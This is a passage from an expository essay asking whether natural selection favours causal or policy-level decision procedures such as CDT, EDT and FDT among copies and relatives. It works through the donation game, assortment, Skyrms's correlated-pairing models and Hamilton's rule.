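# Does evolution favour causal or policy-level decision procedures among copies and relatives?

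## Decision procedures, copies and natural selection

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what the others do. The two fields overlap when agents resemble one another. Clones, siblings and separate runs of one computer program tend to act alike, and an agent that knows this can treat the others' behaviour as fixed or treat its own choice as linked to theirs. Philosophers have disagreed for more than half a century about which approach is rational. Whether natural selection, or an artificial process that works like it, favours one approach over the other is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on how one models the selection.

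The donation game illustrates the difference. Each of two players can give up 1 to provide the other with a benefit of 2. If both give, each ends with 1, and if neither gives, each ends with 0. If only one gives, the giver ends with −1 and the other player with 2. This is a simple prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by not giving, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both give than if neither does.

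### Playing against an exact copy

Suppose the two players are exact copies of each other. They run the same program on the same information, cannot communicate, and each wants only its own payoff. Humans rarely meet such an opponent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that AI systems may do so often, because anyone who has a system's source code or weights can duplicate it.

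An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) reasons that its choice cannot affect what the copy in the other room does. If it assigns probability p to the copy giving, its expected payoff is 2p − 1 from giving and 2p from keeping, so keeping is better by 1 for every value of p. The copy reasons the same way, so both keep and each ends with 0.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent works out what payoff to expect on learning its own choice. If it learns that it gives, it can be sure that the copy gives too, so it expects 1. It expects 0 if it learns that it keeps, so it gives.

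Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends giving, but for a different reason. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should regard its choice as the output of a mathematical function, which may run in more than one place. Here it runs in both rooms. If the function returned "give", both players would give and the agent would have 1; if it returned "keep", both would keep and the agent would have 0. In their own version of the game, played with a psychological twin, two FDT agents cooperate and receive $1,000,000 each, while two CDT agents defect and receive $1,000 each.

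Write U for the agent's utility, A for its act and F for the output of its decision function. Leaving aside anything the agent has observed, the three theories come down to three quantities to maximise:

- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(A = a)].
- EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a].
- FDT: choose the output a with the highest E[U | do(F = a)].

The vertical bar alone means ordinary conditioning, which updates every belief on the news that A = a. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents an outside intervention that sets one variable and changes only what lies downstream of it. CDT intervenes on the agent's act, while FDT intervenes on the function that produces both the agent's act and the copy's. The copy's act is therefore downstream of FDT's intervention but not of CDT's. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein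 and Soares (2020) summarise FDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

Relatives are seldom exact copies, and EDT handles this more easily than FDT. Suppose the other player does the same as the agent with probability q, whichever act the agent picks. An EDT agent then expects 2q − 1 from giving and 2(1 − q) from keeping, so it gives only if q is above 3/4. More generally, it gives when the other player's probability of giving if the agent gives, minus that probability if the agent keeps, exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, here 1/2. FDT has no such formula. It needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, and another of what would follow if a function returned an output that, as a matter of logic, it does not return. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that neither account exists yet. MacDermott and colleagues call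 this an epistemic problem, since nobody can say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would use observation and experiment to learn the dependencies it is supposed to reason with.

Whether it is rational to cooperate with a twin remains in dispute. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defends EDT-style reasoning as the right norm for an agent that is part of the world it models, because such an agent's choices carry information about others that work as it does. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, holds that CDT correctly recommends not cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma as usually stated. His main subject is Newcomb's problem, which opened the debate in 1969. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take $1,000 in plain view. Neal argues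 that most of the temptation to leave the $1,000 goes away once one describes a predictor that could actually exist, working from statistical patterns.

### Two kinds of likeness

EDT and FDT agree about the copy but differ on the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. People with the lesion love to smoke, and 99 per cent of them develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1 per cent of people without it. An agent cannot tell whether it has the lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000.

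If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, an EDT agent expects 11,000 from smoking (a 1 per cent chance of the million, plus the pleasure) and 990,000 from abstaining, so it abstains. A CDT agent smokes, because abstaining does not affect the lesion. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision function and would be there whatever the function returned. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the case as a textbook example of confounding. The average difference in utility between people who smoke and people who do not is distinct from the difference between a world in which everyone smokes and one in which nobody does, and only the latter measures the effect of smoking.

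The example has well-known weaknesses. A careful EDT agent may smoke after all, because once it has noticed its own craving, smoking adds no further bad news. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence. Also, in a population made up entirely of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that was supposed to deter them would not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares concede both points, call the problem "badly confused" and rest their case against EDT on a different example. A truthful predictor sends a householder a letter only if either her house is free of termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying proves that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays, however well it knows its own motives. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether the termites are there.

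The distinction matters in practice for relatives. Two sisters may both give because they inherited the same warm temperament, so that giving is a symptom of a common cause, as smoking is in the lesion case. Or they may both give because they reason in the same way and reach the same conclusion, like the twins. An EDT agent takes both kinds of likeness into account, while an FDT agent considers only the second. Levinstein and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor looks only at eye colour. Even if 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, which makes the predictions good, a blue-eyed FDT agent regards the prediction as settled and takes both boxes too. By the same logic, an FDT agent might refuse to give to a sister when an EDT agent would give. The oddity in the lesion statistics is also a warning for any evolutionary model, because how strongly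 acts correlate depends on which decision procedures are common in the population, and selection changes that.

### What a commitment to a policy buys

In all these cases the agent chooses before it learns anything useful, whereas in Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, it chooses afterwards. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift to the city if it will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

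Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because it already knows it is safe and losing $1,000 would only be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time about both kinds of agent, an agent whose rule is to pay can expect to lose about $11,000 ($1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and $1 million in the other), while an agent whose rule is not to pay can expect to lose $990,000. A CDT agent would bind itself in advance if it could. Without a way to do that, it won't pay, because by the time it has to act, the benefit of the commitment is in the past.

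An FDT agent pays the driver, because it evaluates what its function should return on the input "I have arrived in the city", and the driver's prediction depends on that output. FDT is thus the main example of a policy-level procedure, meaning any procedure that evaluates the rule it implements and not the single act in front of it. MacDermott and colleagues show that FDT changes CDT in two ways, which have different effects. First, it chooses a rule without conditioning on what it has observed, a property that decision theorists call updatelessness. Second, it counts the logical consequences of the rule as well as its physical ones. An updateless version of CDT makes only the first change. By their analysis, it would pay the driver, whose prediction is a physical effect of the agent's disposition, but it would still defect against its twin, since changing the rule in one machine has no physical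 effect on the machine in the next room. EDT is not a policy-level procedure, and it cooperates with the twin but gets left in the desert. An evolutionary result in favour of "policy-level reasoning" may therefore be about keeping promises or about cooperating with copies, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Some causal decision theorists accept this account but conclude that it can be rational to make oneself someone who will pay, and still irrational to pay. Whether or not they are right, selection acts on what agents do and what results from it.

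### What selection counts

An evolutionary model contains types and need not include any reasoning. A type is whatever the model allows successors to inherit. It can be an act such as "always give", a set of wants, or a complete decision procedure. Each type has a fitness, the payoff that determines how many successors it leaves. Fitness differs from utility, which appears in the formulas for CDT, EDT and FDT and describes what an agent wants. An agent that wants warmth or the company of its siblings may leave many descendants or none.

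The usual starting point is the replicator equation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives for the prisoner's dilemma from two assumptions. The population is large and mixes at random, so that the chance of meeting a giver equals the share of givers, x. And each type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's average fitness. For small steps this gives

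dx/dt = x (W_give − W_avg) / W_avg

where W_give is the fitness of givers and W_avg the average. A type grows when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse.

In the donation game with random mixing, a giver earns 2x − 1 on average and a keeper earns 2x, where x is the share of givers. The population average is x, so givers earn less than average in every mixed population. If baseline fitness is 10 and half the population gives, givers score 10, keepers score 11, and the average is 10.5. The share of givers therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 47.6 per cent in one generation. It continues to fall towards zero, and the average payoff falls with it, from 1 when everyone gives to 0 when everyone keeps. The CDT agent compared the same two payoffs, but with a probability in place of the share of givers. This match results from the assumption of random mixing, under which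 a player's type carries no information about its partner's, so it is not evidence that evolution produces causal reasoners.

Imitation can produce the same dynamics as genetic inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a result by the economist Karl Schlag showing that if people occasionally compare their last payoff with that of someone picked at random, and copy a more successful person with a probability proportional to the difference, the spread of their habits follows the replicator equation.

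A type is evolutionarily stable if rare mutants cannot displace it once it is common. In the standard definition, with partners again meeting at random, type S is stable if for every alternative M one of two conditions holds. Either S earns more against S than M does, or the two earn the same against S and S earns more against M than M earns against itself. Keeping meets the first condition, since a keeper earns 0 against a keeper and a giver earns −1. Giving meets neither, since a lone keeper among givers earns 2 while they earn 1 from each other. Stability in this sense does not depend on how well the population fares, and here the stable type leaves everybody with nothing.

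### Relatedness as a difference of two probabilities

To relax random mixing one needs a measure of how far like meets like. Biologists use relatedness, written r. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, defines it for cooperators and defectors as the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does:

r = P(partner gives | I give) − P(partner gives | I keep)

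The right-hand side has the same form as the difference an EDT agent considers when deciding whether to give. That difference expressed one agent's beliefs about one choice, whereas the right-hand side is a frequency in a population, which exists whether or not anybody knows about it.

For strangers who meet at random, both probabilities equal x, and r is 0. For clones, the first is 1 and the second is 0, so r is 1. For siblings, suppose that each child takes its type from one of two unrelated parents, with equal chances. Half the time, two siblings take their type from the same parent and match; otherwise, the sibling's type is a random draw from the population. A giver's sibling therefore gives with probability 1/2 + x/2 and a keeper's sibling with probability x/2, so r is 1/2 at any value of x. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* gives a numerical example that fits this case. Half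 the population carries the trait, and 3/8 of all pairs consist of two carriers, 1/4 are mixed and 3/8 contain none. The probability of having a carrier as a partner is then 3/4 for a carrier and 1/4 for a non-carrier, a difference of 1/2. When unlike types seek each other out, r can also fall below zero, down to −1.

*Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) quotes a warning that r has meaning only relative to the surrounding population, so it is not a percentage of the genome or any other similarity between two individuals taken by themselves, and that "1/2 for brothers" requires quite specific assumptions. People often misread that 1/2 as the share of genes siblings have in common. Two strangers may share nearly all their DNA and still have r = 0, if they resemble each other no more than they resemble anybody else. For the same reason, r need not involve family at all.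 Economists call the same difference the index of assortativity, a term that *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation* (Sobkowicz 2003) takes from Theodore Bergstrom. It applies just as well to people who choose like-minded partners, or to programs that a server pairs by version number. Biologists know r best from Hamilton's rule, which weighs r times the benefit against the cost and whose generality is still disputed.

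### Acts, motives and procedures

In a population of givers, at least three different things may have spread. The first is the act itself, with individuals giving automatically. The second is a motive, such as concern for the partner, which can lead even a causal reasoner to give. For example, a CDT agent that values each unit of its partner's payoff at 0.6 of a unit of its own gains 1.2 and loses 1 by giving, so it gives. The third is a decision procedure, such as FDT, in an agent that cares only about itself. All three types earn 1 against their own copies, so selection does not favour any of them over the others if individuals only ever play this game against their own copies.

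The three givers stop behaving alike as soon as circumstances change. The table shows what they do in the original game and two others, with a selfish CDT agent for comparison. In one, the agent knows that its partner is a stranger who always keeps. In the other, it faces its copy again, but giving reduces its payoff by 1.5 instead of 1.

| Agent | Exact copy, cost 1 | Stranger who always keeps, cost 1 | Exact copy, cost 1.5 |
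|---|---|---|---|
| Gives by reflex | gives | gives | gives |
| CDT with concern for the partner (weight 0.6) | gives | gives | keeps |
| FDT, selfish | gives | keeps | gives |
| CDT, selfish | keeps | keeps | keeps |

A proof that giving spreads among relatives therefore does not show that they evolve to reason as FDT or EDT prescribes, because they could give out of an evolved reflex or affection instead. To show that a decision procedure has an advantage of its own, a model must have it compete with rival procedures in situations where they lead to different acts.

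Models of such competition differ in several assumptions, and their conclusions depend heavily on them. Who meets whom determines r, and therefore whether a giver's partner is more likely to give than a keeper's. What successors inherit determines which of the three questions a model can address. If they inherit only acts, the model cannot show which decision procedures evolution favours. What agents can see of each other matters most for the selfish FDT agent in the table, which must know whether it faces a copy or a habitual keeper. It loses its advantage to any type that can pass for a copy and then keep.

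The remaining assumption is about what the selection process compares. Sjölander proposes scoring a decision theory by how well people would do on average if some authority imposed it on the whole population through education or policy. By that measure, a procedure that makes everyone give scores 1, and one that makes everyone keep scores 0. The replicator equation instead compares types within the same population. When they meet at random, keepers always score 1 more than givers, even as the spread of keepers lowers the average. Sjölander's measure fits an engineer who installs one program on every machine, while the replicator comparison fits programs that compete for places on those machines.

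## How pairing like with like changes what spreads

Keepers win the donation game when partners meet at random. If like types meet more often than they would by chance (assortment), givers have better partners on average, which can outweigh what they lose by giving. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1994) pointed out in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* that decision theorists already had the mathematics for this. A type's fitness under random pairing has the form of one standard formula for expected utility, and its fitness under assortment has the form of the rival formula that EDT uses.

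### Savage's average and Jeffrey's

Write F(A, B) for the payoff that type A gets against type B, and P(B) for B's share of the population. If individuals pair at random, the expected fitness of A is

W(A) = Σ P(B) F(A, B)

where the sum runs over all the types B. The weights are the same for every A. The statistician Leonard Savage calculated expected utility in this way in 1954, weighting what an act yields in each state of the world by the plain probability of that state. Under assortment, A's partners are no longer a fair sample of the population, so the weights have to be the shares of each type among the partners that A actually meets:

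W(A) = Σ P(B | A) F(A, B)

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey valued acts the same way in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), weighting each state by its probability given the act. The two formulas agree when an individual's type carries no information about its partner's, so Jeffrey's formula covers random pairing as a special case. Skyrms (2002) later derived Hamilton's rule from Jeffrey's formula in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*.

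Skyrms's example is a prisoner's dilemma between Max and Moritz, named after the pranksters in a German picture story. Each gets the following payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.6 |

Suppose Max thinks Moritz is equally likely to cooperate or defect. By Savage's formula, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so Max defects. Now suppose Max also thinks Moritz is very similar to him and will make the same choice with probability 0.9. By Jeffrey's formula, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so Max cooperates, even though defecting would get him more whatever Moritz did.

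The same figures describe a population, half cooperators and half defectors, in which nine out of ten of each individual's partners are of its own type. Relatedness (r) is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Cooperators have a fitness of 0.81 and defectors 0.64, so the share of cooperators rises from 50 to about 56 per cent in one generation. If r stays at 0.8, it keeps rising until no defectors are left.

With weaker assortment, the outcome can depend on how common cooperators are at the start. It doesn't in the donation game, where givers do better than keepers whenever r is above 1/2. But with Max and Moritz's payoffs, cooperators need an r above 2/3 to spread when they are very rare, while an r just above 1/4 is enough to protect them once nearly everyone cooperates. This is because defecting earns a player 0.6 more than cooperating against a defector, but only 0.1 more against a cooperator.

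If every individual meets only its own type, r is 1. Cooperators then earn 0.9 and defectors earn 0.6. Defecting would still be the better reply to either kind of partner, but no defector meets a cooperator. The ratio of cooperators to defectors grows by half each generation, so cooperators who start as 1 per cent of the population are in the majority after twelve generations.

Skyrms proved two general results about correlated pairing. First, it can lead selection to favour a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative against every possible partner. This cannot happen with random pairing. Second, under perfect correlation, selection must favour a strictly efficient strategy if one exists, meaning one that earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against itself. When types meet only themselves, these are the only payoffs anyone receives,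 so the type with the highest one outgrows the rest at a steady rate. Selection then gives the same ranking as Sjölander's measure.

### Cooperators that look for each other

Skyrms also studied processes that could produce correlation. In his two-stage model, individuals first pair at random, and two cooperators who meet recognise each other and play together. The others pair at random again among themselves and play whoever they get.

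Let x be the share of cooperators. A fraction x of them find each other in the first stage. The pool then contains x(1 − x) cooperators and 1 − x defectors, so cooperators make up x/(1 + x) of it. Over both stages, a cooperator ends up with a cooperator with probability 2x/(1 + x), and a defector does so with probability x/(1 + x). Their expected payoffs are therefore

- cooperators: 1.8x / (1 + x)
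- defectors: (x + 0.6) / (1 + x)

The two are equal when x is 3/4. Cooperation takes over if more than 75 per cent of the population cooperates and disappears if less does, so both pure populations are stable.

Relatedness in this model is x/(1 + x). It is close to zero when cooperators are rare, because they have few others to recognise, and approaches 1/2 when they are common. This kind of recognition can protect cooperation but cannot get it started from a few mutants. In the donation game it cannot protect cooperation either, because relatedness would have to exceed 1/2 and never does.

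Repeated play also creates correlation, and it too leaves both cooperation and defection stable. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) considers a dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 1. After each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another round with the same partner. "Tit for tat" players cooperate at first and then copy the partner's last move. Their expected payoff is 7.5 against each other and 4 against an unconditional defector, who can expect 7 against them and 5 against another defector. Tit for tat spreads only if it begins with more than two thirds of the population, so from an equal split everyone ends up defecting.

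### Clusters on a line

Cooperators can also meet each other simply because they live side by side. In Skyrms's one-dimensional spatial example, small clusters of cooperators grow, though defectors persist at the edges.

Max and Moritz's payoffs can be used to work through the mechanism by hand. Suppose that everyone on a long line plays both immediate neighbours, then copies the highest scorer within two places, or changes nothing if they scored highest themselves. Three cooperators in a row, with defectors on both sides, score 0.9, 1.8 and 0.9. The defectors next to them score 1.6, because each exploits one cooperator and also plays one defector. The middle cooperator is within two places of these defectors and scores more than they do, so they copy it. The cluster grows by one at each end in every generation. Two cooperators on their own would vanish, because neither has cooperators on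 both sides.

Defectors do not die out so easily. A lone defector in a long row of cooperators scores 2, and its two nearest neighbours on each side copy it. This group of five shrinks to three and then to one, and then the cycle repeats. The rule for copying matters as much as the rule for playing. If individuals could copy only their immediate neighbours, the original three cooperators would survive but never spread, because no defector could see the cooperator who was doing well. Skyrms likewise says in his 2007 lecture that cooperation spreads reliably among neighbours only if individuals can imitate people from a wider area than the one in which they interact.

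### Ratifiability and stability

The usual definition of evolutionary stability assumes random pairing, under which a rare mutant almost never meets another mutant, but under assortment it may do so often. In Max and Moritz's game, defection is stable by the usual definition and cooperation is not, yet cooperation takes over when each strategy is always paired with itself. Skyrms adapted an idea of Jeffrey's to extend the definition.

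In the second edition of his book (1983), Jeffrey proposed that agents should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility given the probabilities the agent would hold after deciding on it. Suppose Max has decided to cooperate and therefore thinks it 90 per cent likely that Moritz will too. Max expects 0.81 from cooperating. Defecting at the last moment wouldn't change Moritz's act, so Max would expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 from it. Cooperating is therefore not ratifiable. If Max has decided to defect, he expects 0.64 from defecting and only 0.09 from switching, so defecting is ratifiable. In this case Jeffrey's amended theory agrees with CDT.

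Skyrms calls his variant adaptive ratifiability. A strategy is adaptively ratifiable if its fitness, calculated by Jeffrey's formula, is above the population average in every mixed population close enough to the one where everybody plays it. Such a strategy recovers its lost share after a small invasion. When partners meet at random, the condition reduces to ordinary evolutionary stability, which is why Skyrms regards it as the right generalisation. The definition has to refer to nearby populations because whom a type meets is undefined when the type is absent.

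Both pure strategies meet the condition in the two-stage model. When 99 per cent of the population cooperates, cooperators earn about 0.90 and defectors 0.80. When 1 per cent cooperates, cooperators earn about 0.02 and defectors 0.60.

Jeffrey's and Skyrms's tests are similar in form, but cooperation with a near-copy fails Jeffrey's and can pass Skyrms's. In Jeffrey's test, a last-minute change of mind has no effect on what Moritz, the near-copy, will do. In Skyrms's, the change is a mutation that an individual is born with, so a defecting mutant in an assorted population has different partners from the cooperators around it.

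### Does selection therefore favour EDT?

Jeffrey's formula both guides EDT agents and predicts what spreads under assortment, but this does not show that selection favours EDT whenever like meets like. Nobody in Skyrms's models deliberates, because the types are hard-wired acts. Only the theorist calculates a conditional expectation, so a causal decision theorist can accept all of Skyrms's results. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) credits the philosopher Elliott Sober with the observation that correlation can make cooperation evolve in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma even though defecting is still rational.

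An EDT agent also would not always do what the successful type does. If siblings have an r of 1/2 and the cost of giving falls from 1 to 0.8, hard-wired givers now spread, since r times the benefit is 1. But a sibling who knows that she carries the giving type, and can override it on this occasion, should keep according to EDT. Her sister's chance of giving depends on what they both inherited, which she already knows, so her own act gives her no further evidence about what her sister will do. This is the tickle defence again. If she did not know her type and took her own act as the main evidence of it, EDT could favour giving.

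Conditional fitness also includes correlations that have nothing to do with what an act causes. Suppose givers happen to live in a fertile valley, and their children inherit both the habit and the land. Givers will then leave more descendants, and giving will spread, even if it benefits nobody. Treating that success as a reason to give would be the mistake that critics of EDT see in the smoking lesion case.

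In the lesion case, selection works against EDT when the types are decision procedures. If the lesion strikes at random, whatever procedure an individual has inherited, an EDT agent who abstains because of the statistics gets cancer as often as a CDT or FDT agent who smokes. The EDT agent also misses the pleasure, so it leaves fewer successors if pleasure and health both add to fitness. Jeffrey's formula still predicts this result if one conditions on the inherited procedure, but EDT agents condition on the act they are about to perform.

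*Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* compares two mathematically equivalent ways biologists account for altruism. Direct fitness counts what an individual receives from correlated partners, and leaves it unclear what causes what. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effects on itself and, weighted by r, on its relatives. The paper argues that only inclusive fitness separates the causes properly, much as CDT does.

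Skyrms argues in a 2007 lecture that every explanation of cooperation in a real prisoner's dilemma works by creating correlation between the players' acts. But cooperation can evolve both through correlation that a CDT agent would take into account and through correlation that it would ignore. Against a tit for tat player, cooperating in one round brings about cooperation in the next, so a CDT agent that values later rounds enough will cooperate. In the haystack model, which Skyrms takes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, mice colonise haystacks at random in the autumn, breed there for several generations and scatter in the spring. Stacks with only cooperators produce the most mice, so cooperators come to live mostly with other cooperators. But no mouse's act influences its partner's, so a CDT agent in a haystack would defect.

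People may nevertheless use something like EDT. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) suggest in *Models and Reality* that those who cooperate in one-shot experiments may think of the other player as similar to themselves and conclude that "whatever I do, he'll do too". They think this reasoning confuses correlation with causation, a mistake they say people also make in Newcomb's problem. They present this explanation as worth exploring but offer no data to test it, and an inherited habit of cooperating could produce the same behaviour in the laboratory.

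### Where the correlation comes from

D'Arms and colleagues also questioned the assumption, on which these results depend, that individuals are especially likely to meet their own type. They were criticising Skyrms's book *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), which used this correlation to explain why people tend to divide things equally. In its main example, two players each demand a share of a cake, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than the whole. Modest players demand 1/3, fair players 1/2 and greedy players 2/3.

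With random pairing, some populations become entirely fair, and others end up half modest and half greedy, with everyone earning 1/3 on average. Skyrms then made each type meet its own kind more often than chance, with a correlation of 0.2, and every population that contained any fair players became entirely fair.

Shared genes could produce such correlation, but D'Arms and colleagues objected that Skyrms had given no reason to think people inherit bargaining strategies genetically. Skyrms also wanted his account to cover cultural change. Some correlation is plausible if children learn strategies from their parents and elders. It is less plausible if people choose strategies for their payoffs, since someone surrounded by modest players does best to be greedy. Also, only fair players gain by finding their own type. Modest players get their third from anybody, and greedy players want to avoid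 one another.

D'Arms and colleagues simulated populations that reflected these interests. When only the fair players sought their own kind, again at 0.2, some populations once more ended up as a mix of modest and greedy players. When the greedy players also avoided each other to the same degree, the set of starting points that led to this mix grew by about 67 per cent. It grew by roughly another 13 per cent when searching reduced a player's payoff.

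By a calculation using Skyrms's formulas, whether a few fair players can spread depends on how greedy players pair. If greedy players meet each other more often than chance, they earn less, and a population without fair players settles at 5/8 modest. A few fair newcomers, who pair with each other at a correlation of 0.2, then find a compatible partner 70 per cent of the time and earn 0.35, more than the residents' 1/3. If greedy players pair at random instead, the population settles at one half modest. The same newcomers then find a compatible partner only 60 per cent of the time, earn 0.30 and die out.

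The donation game has a similar conflict, because givers and keepers both want a giver as a partner. When there are only two types, keepers can meet more givers only if givers meet more keepers. Partner choice can therefore raise or lower r, depending on which type is better at getting givers as partners.

When unlike types meet more often than they would by chance, selection can favour individuals that harm themselves but harm their partners more. Skyrms describes a game called Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. If each type always meets the other, cooperators earn 1 and defectors earn 2, so defectors spread. Nearness does not always help cooperators either. One strain of *E. coli* makes a poison that kills other strains, although making it reduces the strain's own reproduction. In laboratory experiments that Skyrms cites, the strain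 could not invade a population in a well-stirred beaker, but a clump of poisoners could take over in a petri dish, where bacteria mostly affect their neighbours.

Skyrms replied to D'Arms and colleagues in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*. He proved that his bargaining model with a correlation of 0.2 is structurally stable, so any small enough change to its equations leaves the general pattern of outcomes the same. Fair division also still wins if the replicator equation is replaced by any other process in which types with above-average fitness grow and those with below-average fitness shrink.

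Skyrms agreed that larger changes in the correlation can reverse the result. In his equations, the mixture of modest and greedy players becomes stable against fair newcomers once the correlation falls below 1/6, not far from the 0.2 he assumed. He suspected that stronger sorting of the kind D'Arms and colleagues had modelled would make the mixture unstable again, although they had reported the opposite trend in their simulations. He also accepted that a full explanation of fair division needs independent arguments for the assumed degree of correlation, so the objection succeeds on its main point.

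In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) studied how correlation can arise within a model. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each player divided ten dimes with each of its eight neighbours, then copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than it had. Fair division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about sixteen generations on average. With random pairing and the replicator equation, it took over in about 62 per cent of runs. To find out whether the grid or the imitation rule was responsible, they kept the rule but drew new "neighbours" at random in every generation, and fair division took over in about 68 per cent of runs.

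The difference arises at the borders between groups. A player who demands six dimes at the edge of a fair region earns at most 30 dimes, from five compatible neighbours. The fair players next to them earn 35, and those one row further back earn 40, so the fair region expands.

This answers the objection that a theorist must simply assume the correlation, at least for people who stay in one place and copy those around them. It does not cover partner choice, because nobody on the grid can avoid a neighbour. Fair division was also already stable under random pairing, and the grid only made a population more likely to reach it, whereas givers in the donation game, which is a prisoner's dilemma, cannot persist without the correlation.

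## What kin selection makes relatives act as if they want

Givers survive in the donation game only if they are more likely than keepers to meet a giver. Among animals this often happens because relatives inherit the same types and tend to live close together. Biologists call selection that works through such meetings between relatives kin selection. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton worked out when it favours costly help. He also proposed that individuals shaped by it would behave as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) stress that these claims are separate. The second claim, about what an individual appears to want, can fail even when the first correctly predicts which type spreads in a population.

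### Hamilton's rule

Suppose that giving costs the giver c and brings its partner b. A giver always pays c, and receives b if its partner gives too. A keeper pays nothing, and receives b if its partner gives. Measured from the same baseline, their fitnesses are

- W(give) = b × P(partner gives | I give) − c
- W(keep) = b × P(partner gives | I keep)

The difference between the two probabilities is relatedness, r, so givers are ahead by rb − c. They spread when

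rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule, which Skyrms derives in another way. If partners met at random, keepers would be fitter than givers by exactly c. With assortment, givers meet more givers than they would by chance, which raises their fitness, and keepers meet fewer, which lowers theirs. Together, these changes shift the difference in fitness by rb in the givers' favour, so giving spreads if rb is greater than c.

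In the donation game, where b is 2 and c is 1, this gives the threshold of 1/2 mentioned earlier. Giving takes over among clones and dies out among half-siblings, whose r is 1/4. Full siblings, whose r is 1/2, are exactly at the threshold. Hamilton illustrated this case in 1971, with 2 added to every payoff, and observed that siblings no longer had any incentive to let each other down.

Okasha and Martens show that the share of givers, x, changes in one generation by (rb − c) x(1 − x) divided by average fitness. The direction of change therefore does not depend on how common givers are, provided r stays constant. A constant r is a reasonable assumption if who meets whom depends on something unrelated to giving, such as how far the young disperse.

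### A mutant and its unmutated sister

Relatedness depends on whether individuals share the type under selection, not on their overall similarity. Suppose a cell divides into two daughters that are identical except that a new mutation makes one of them a giver. The daughters play the donation game together. If baseline fitness is 10, the mutant scores 9 and her sister 12. The mutant gains nothing from being nearly identical to her sister, because her sister lacks the mutation for giving.

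When the mutant's own descendants divide, both daughters inherit the mutation. Each daughter both gives and receives, so she scores 11, while daughters in the unmutated line score 10. The mutation declines relative to its rival once, then grows by a tenth relative to it in every later generation.

Sexual reproduction has a similar effect. Skyrms considers a rare mutation that makes anyone with a single copy of it cooperate. Each of a carrier's offspring has an even chance of inheriting the mutation, so about half of a carrier's siblings carry it too. The exception is the individual in whom the mutation first arose, whose siblings all lack it. Non-carriers hardly ever have carrier siblings, so r is about 1/2. As Wild and West (2026) point out in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, a mutation can thus be rare in the population and still common among those who interact.

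The same caution applies if the mutation changes a decision procedure. The first FDT agent in a family of CDT agents has sisters who share its memories, senses and wants but do not run its decision function. If it gave to them because they were so much like itself, it would lose what it gave and get nothing back.

Help among relatives can also fail to evolve because relatives compete. Suppose each pair's offspring compete only with one another, for two places in the next generation. A pair of clones fills two places whether both give or both keep, so giving cannot spread even though r is 1. Biologists call this a cancellation effect. *Inclusive Fitness* (van Veelen, Allen and colleagues, 2016) describes its discovery as the most important advance in the understanding of kin selection. For help to evolve, individuals must be more closely related to those they help than to those they compete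 with.

### A selfish EDT agent and an altruistic CDT agent

Very different agents can obey Hamilton's rule. A selfish EDT agent, for example, gives when the statistical link between its partner's act and its own exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. If it believes this link equals r, its actual strength in the population, it expects to gain rb − c by giving, so it gives when rb exceeds c.

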